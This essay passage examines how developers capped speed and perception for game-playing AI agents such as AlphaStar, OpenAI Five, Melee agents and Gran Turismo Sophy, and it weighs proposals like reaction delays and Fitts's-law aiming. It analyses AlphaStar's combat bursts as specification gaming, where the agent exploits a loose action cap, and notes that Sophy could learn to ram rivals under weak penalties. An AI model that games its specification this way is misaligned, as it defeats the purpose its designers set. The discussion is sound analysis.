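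The case for specification gaming is weakest on whether training pushed AlphaStar towards the loophole. The term implies that a program learned a behaviour, with or without intent, because a flawed specification rewarded it. AlphaStar may have fought in bursts partly because it had learned from people, who do the same. David Silver explained that it first learned how long to wait between actions from human replays, and that reinforcement learning could then lengthen or shorten the waits. For the December agents, DeepMind published no comparison of the waits in combat before and after reinforcement learning. If the waits had become much shorter while AlphaStar built more Stalkers, that would have been good evidence that it had learned to exploit the cap.

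In the *Nature* experiment with different caps, agents with looser caps did worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggested that these agents may have spent their training refining micro. If so, training can favour speed when the rules allow it, even at the expense of overall strength. However, the agents in this experiment were not the ones that beat MaNa.

The bursts were probably specification gaming in the broad sense that Krakovna and colleagues use, since AlphaStar kept to the rule while defeating its purpose. But they are a poor example of a program finding a trick its designers could not have foreseen, because DeepMind set the limit too loosely and AlphaStar took advantage of it.

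#### Missing heroes and invulnerable couriers

A loose cap can let a program win through play that the cap was meant to prevent. Leaving heroes out of OpenAI Five's games takes options away from both teams. This may still favour one team, but it doesn't give the program a forbidden way to win. It is uncertain whether the program would play as well with those heroes in the game.

The two gaps also needed different remedies. More matches under the December cap would only have produced more bursts, so DeepMind had to change the rule. OpenAI could have filled its gap by training and testing the program with the other heroes, without changing any limit on speed or view. Until then, it could describe the result as a win at 17-hero Dota. Spectators could see which heroes were missing, but anyone who looked only at AlphaStar's low average APM would have missed its bursts.

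The invulnerable couriers in OpenAI's early matches were closer to AlphaStar's loose speed cap, because they too gave a program a source of strength it would not have had in an ordinary game. They kept it steadily supplied with healing items for its attacks.

### Proposals for better limits

#### A longer delay

One commenter on Korzekwa's study thought that a signal delay of 400 to 500 ms could replace all the other limits. A program that detects damage to a Stalker half a second late can't save the unit at the last moment, however quickly and precisely it acts, so it would have to plan further ahead.

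A reaction delay can sharply reduce an agent's performance in a fast fighting game. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes agents that reacted in 33 ms, compared with over 200 ms for people. Agents with an added delay of two or four frames still played fairly well, but performance fell sharply at around six to ten frames.

Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, explain why. When an agent's actions are delayed by *d* steps, each one takes effect in a situation the agent hasn't seen yet. To choose well, the agent has to consider the *d* earlier actions that are still waiting to take effect. If it can choose from |*A*| actions at each step, the number of situations it has to distinguish grows by a factor of |*A*|ᵈ. With ten possible actions and a delay of six steps, that factor is a million.

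Their solution was to train a second network, *P*, to predict how the game would change. It starts from the last state the agent has seen, *s*₀, and applies the waiting actions one at a time:

*s*ᵢ₊₁ = *P*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

After *d* predictions, the agent has estimated the state in which its new action will take effect, and it chooses an action for that state. Firoiu and colleagues took the idea from research on human perception, which suggests that the brain constantly anticipates the near future. This would explain how people return a tennis serve despite their slow reactions.

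Professor Pro, the top *Melee* player in Britain, played against agents with and without prediction. An agent without prediction, with an average reaction time of about 208 ms, lost all six of its games despite seven days of training. An agent with prediction and the same delay won three of its eight games after three days of training. Another agent with prediction, slowed to about 242 ms, won two of seven. The number of games is small, but prediction seems to have recovered much of the performance lost to the delay.

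A delay therefore slows a program's response to surprises but still lets it anticipate events. A Stalker under steady fire loses health at a fairly predictable rate, so AlphaStar might have learned to order its jump half a second early. A delay also doesn't limit how many actions a program takes. Firoiu and colleagues put the rate of an agent that acts on every second frame at 1,800 APM, while top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400. The proposed delay of 400 to 500 ms is also well above the average human reaction time in simple tests, so it would do more to isolate decision-making than to equalise physical conditions.

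#### Mistakes and slower aiming

Random click errors would limit precision, which OpenAI and DeepMind had not restricted, and make it risky to pick one damaged Stalker out of a crowd. But AlphaStar selected units by their identifiers instead of clicking, so DeepMind would have had to define an error, such as selecting a neighbouring unit. A fixed error rate would also spoil slow, careful orders as often as hurried ones, whereas people make more mistakes when they hurry. If the program had actions to spare, it could repeat an order until it worked, so DeepMind would still need to cap its actions.

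Fitts's law, a well-established rule about pointing movements, offers a more human relation between speed and accuracy. It gives the average time a person needs to hit a target as

time = *a* + *b* × log₂(2*D* / *W*)

where *D* is the distance to the target, *W* is its width, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers measure for a particular person and device. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds *b* to the time. If *b* were 100 ms, reaching a Stalker 16 widths away would take 200 ms longer than reaching one four widths away.

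A rule based on Fitts's law would make a program take longer to select single Stalkers in a crowd, but would still let it press familiar keys quickly, as people do. To apply the rule, DeepMind would have had to give AlphaStar a pointer that moved across the screen and set separate limits for the keyboard. The rule would not have limited what AlphaStar could see or how soon it could start to respond.

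#### Counting only useful actions

The December limit was based partly on useless human clicks, and AlphaStar could use that allowance for useful orders. A cap on effective APM would address this, and DeepMind may have been trying something similar with its later limit on non-duplicate actions. But setting such a cap requires deciding which commands are useful, and people disagree about that.

The cap would also have to be based on human speeds in combat, not on the peaks players reach by holding down a key. Even then, it would count a perfectly aimed order the same as a clumsy one, and it could still allow inhumanly fast bursts if they were short enough.

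#### A screen and a simulated mouse

The most thorough proposal was to give the program a simulated mouse and the picture that a player sees. The mouse might also have momentum, so that the program would have to speed it up and slow it down as an arm does. AlphaStar would then have lost its exact health values and its ability to select any set of units at once. But a simulated mouse without realistic limits could still move and click much faster than a hand, and the picture would not slow the program's reactions.

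Humans and programs don't take in quite the same information even from the same picture, because, as Canaan and colleagues point out, human eyes have blind spots and see less detail away from the centre of vision. They consider requiring a robot arm at a real keyboard an extreme demand that would distract researchers from other problems in games. One commenter on Korzekwa's study expected an agent with a screen and mouse to play much like AlphaStar, but only after more computation. Such an interface would come closest to equal physical conditions, but it would be a poor test of decision-making alone, because a program could lose by misreading the screen.

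#### Limits below human ability

A simpler suggestion in that discussion was to estimate human ability and set the program's limits slightly below it. A win would then be hard to explain by anything except better decisions, though a loss would prove little.

In the *Nature* experiment, halving the cap barely weakened the test agent, which suggests that AlphaStar could also have played under the lower cap with little loss of strength. Testing a version with that cap on Battle.net would have given DeepMind much better evidence that AlphaStar did not depend on speed.

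### How later developers wrote their rules

Not every developer adopted stricter limits after the dispute over AlphaStar. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes StarCraft Commander, a program from the Beijing company inspir.ai that learned in much the same way as AlphaStar but with far less computation. It played only Terran, and its setup was otherwise similar to that of the first AlphaStar, which had no camera. Its developers knew that the later AlphaStar had a camera and tighter action limits, but they had developed their program at around the time of the first version.

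StarCraft Commander won all its test matches against invited players, who ranged from Diamond, the third-highest league, to Grandmaster. It then beat two top professionals 2–0 each in a live event. Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to show that a program could be strong with less computation, and the older setup was good enough for that. The wins don't help settle whether AlphaStar's view of the whole map or its speed decided the December games.

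Wang and colleagues also mention TStarBot-X, a 2020 program that played Zerg and did about as well as two human players from the Master league, neither of whom specialised in Zerg. TLO had been at a similar disadvantage when he played Protoss against AlphaStar.

Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony AI's program for a PlayStation racing game, had to follow rules that are much harder to express as numbers. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that it beat four of the game's best drivers. Racing drivers may fight hard for position but must not drive into each other carelessly, and human referees called stewards decide who was at fault.

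Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* explains that the program could detect contact with another car but could not determine whether it was at fault or whether the contact deserved a penalty. If the developers had penalized it for every collision, other drivers could have bullied it off the road. With too few penalties, it might have learned to win by ramming other cars. The developers considered training a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled collisions, so they wrote penalty rules by hand, using the data they had and conversations with stewards.

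Sony AI reports that the program's behaviour improved rapidly within a single week. Its agents received two collision infractions and one warning in all, and the human drivers received one infraction. The agents' record was slightly worse, but the numbers are too small to mean much.

DeepMind discarded any actions AlphaStar took above its cap, so AlphaStar could not exceed it. Sony AI subtracted penalties for collisions from the reward, and a program trained this way may still collide if it gains more reward than it loses. It may also learn a kind of contact that the written rules fail to punish. But stewards judge the driving itself and can penalise conduct that the developers did not anticipate. AlphaStar's matches had no such referee, so when the commentator RotterdaM called its Stalker control inhuman, nobody had the authority to rule on it.

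In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a 2026 match under equal physical conditions between Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, and the best human team at *League of Legends*, a game similar to Dota 2. Under the terms quoted in *TLoL* (2025), Grok could watch the monitor only through a camera, with vision no better than 20/20, and could not react or click faster than a human. VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* adds that Grok would have no direct access to the game's code or data.

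Sheep Esports reported that T1, the reigning world champions, had accepted and that a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's developer, was willing to discuss the idea. The date and other details were unclear, and there appear to be no reports that the match has taken place.

Musk's terms would exclude the structured data that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five received, but they leave much of the old dispute unresolved. A camera that is equally sharp across the whole monitor captures more at once than a person with 20/20 vision, who sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze. A click rate "no faster than human" could mean a professional's average over a game or a peak of 600 APM while switching between units, and DeepMind ran into trouble over this difference. The terms also set no limit on how accurately Grok could click, or on how five copies of it could share information.
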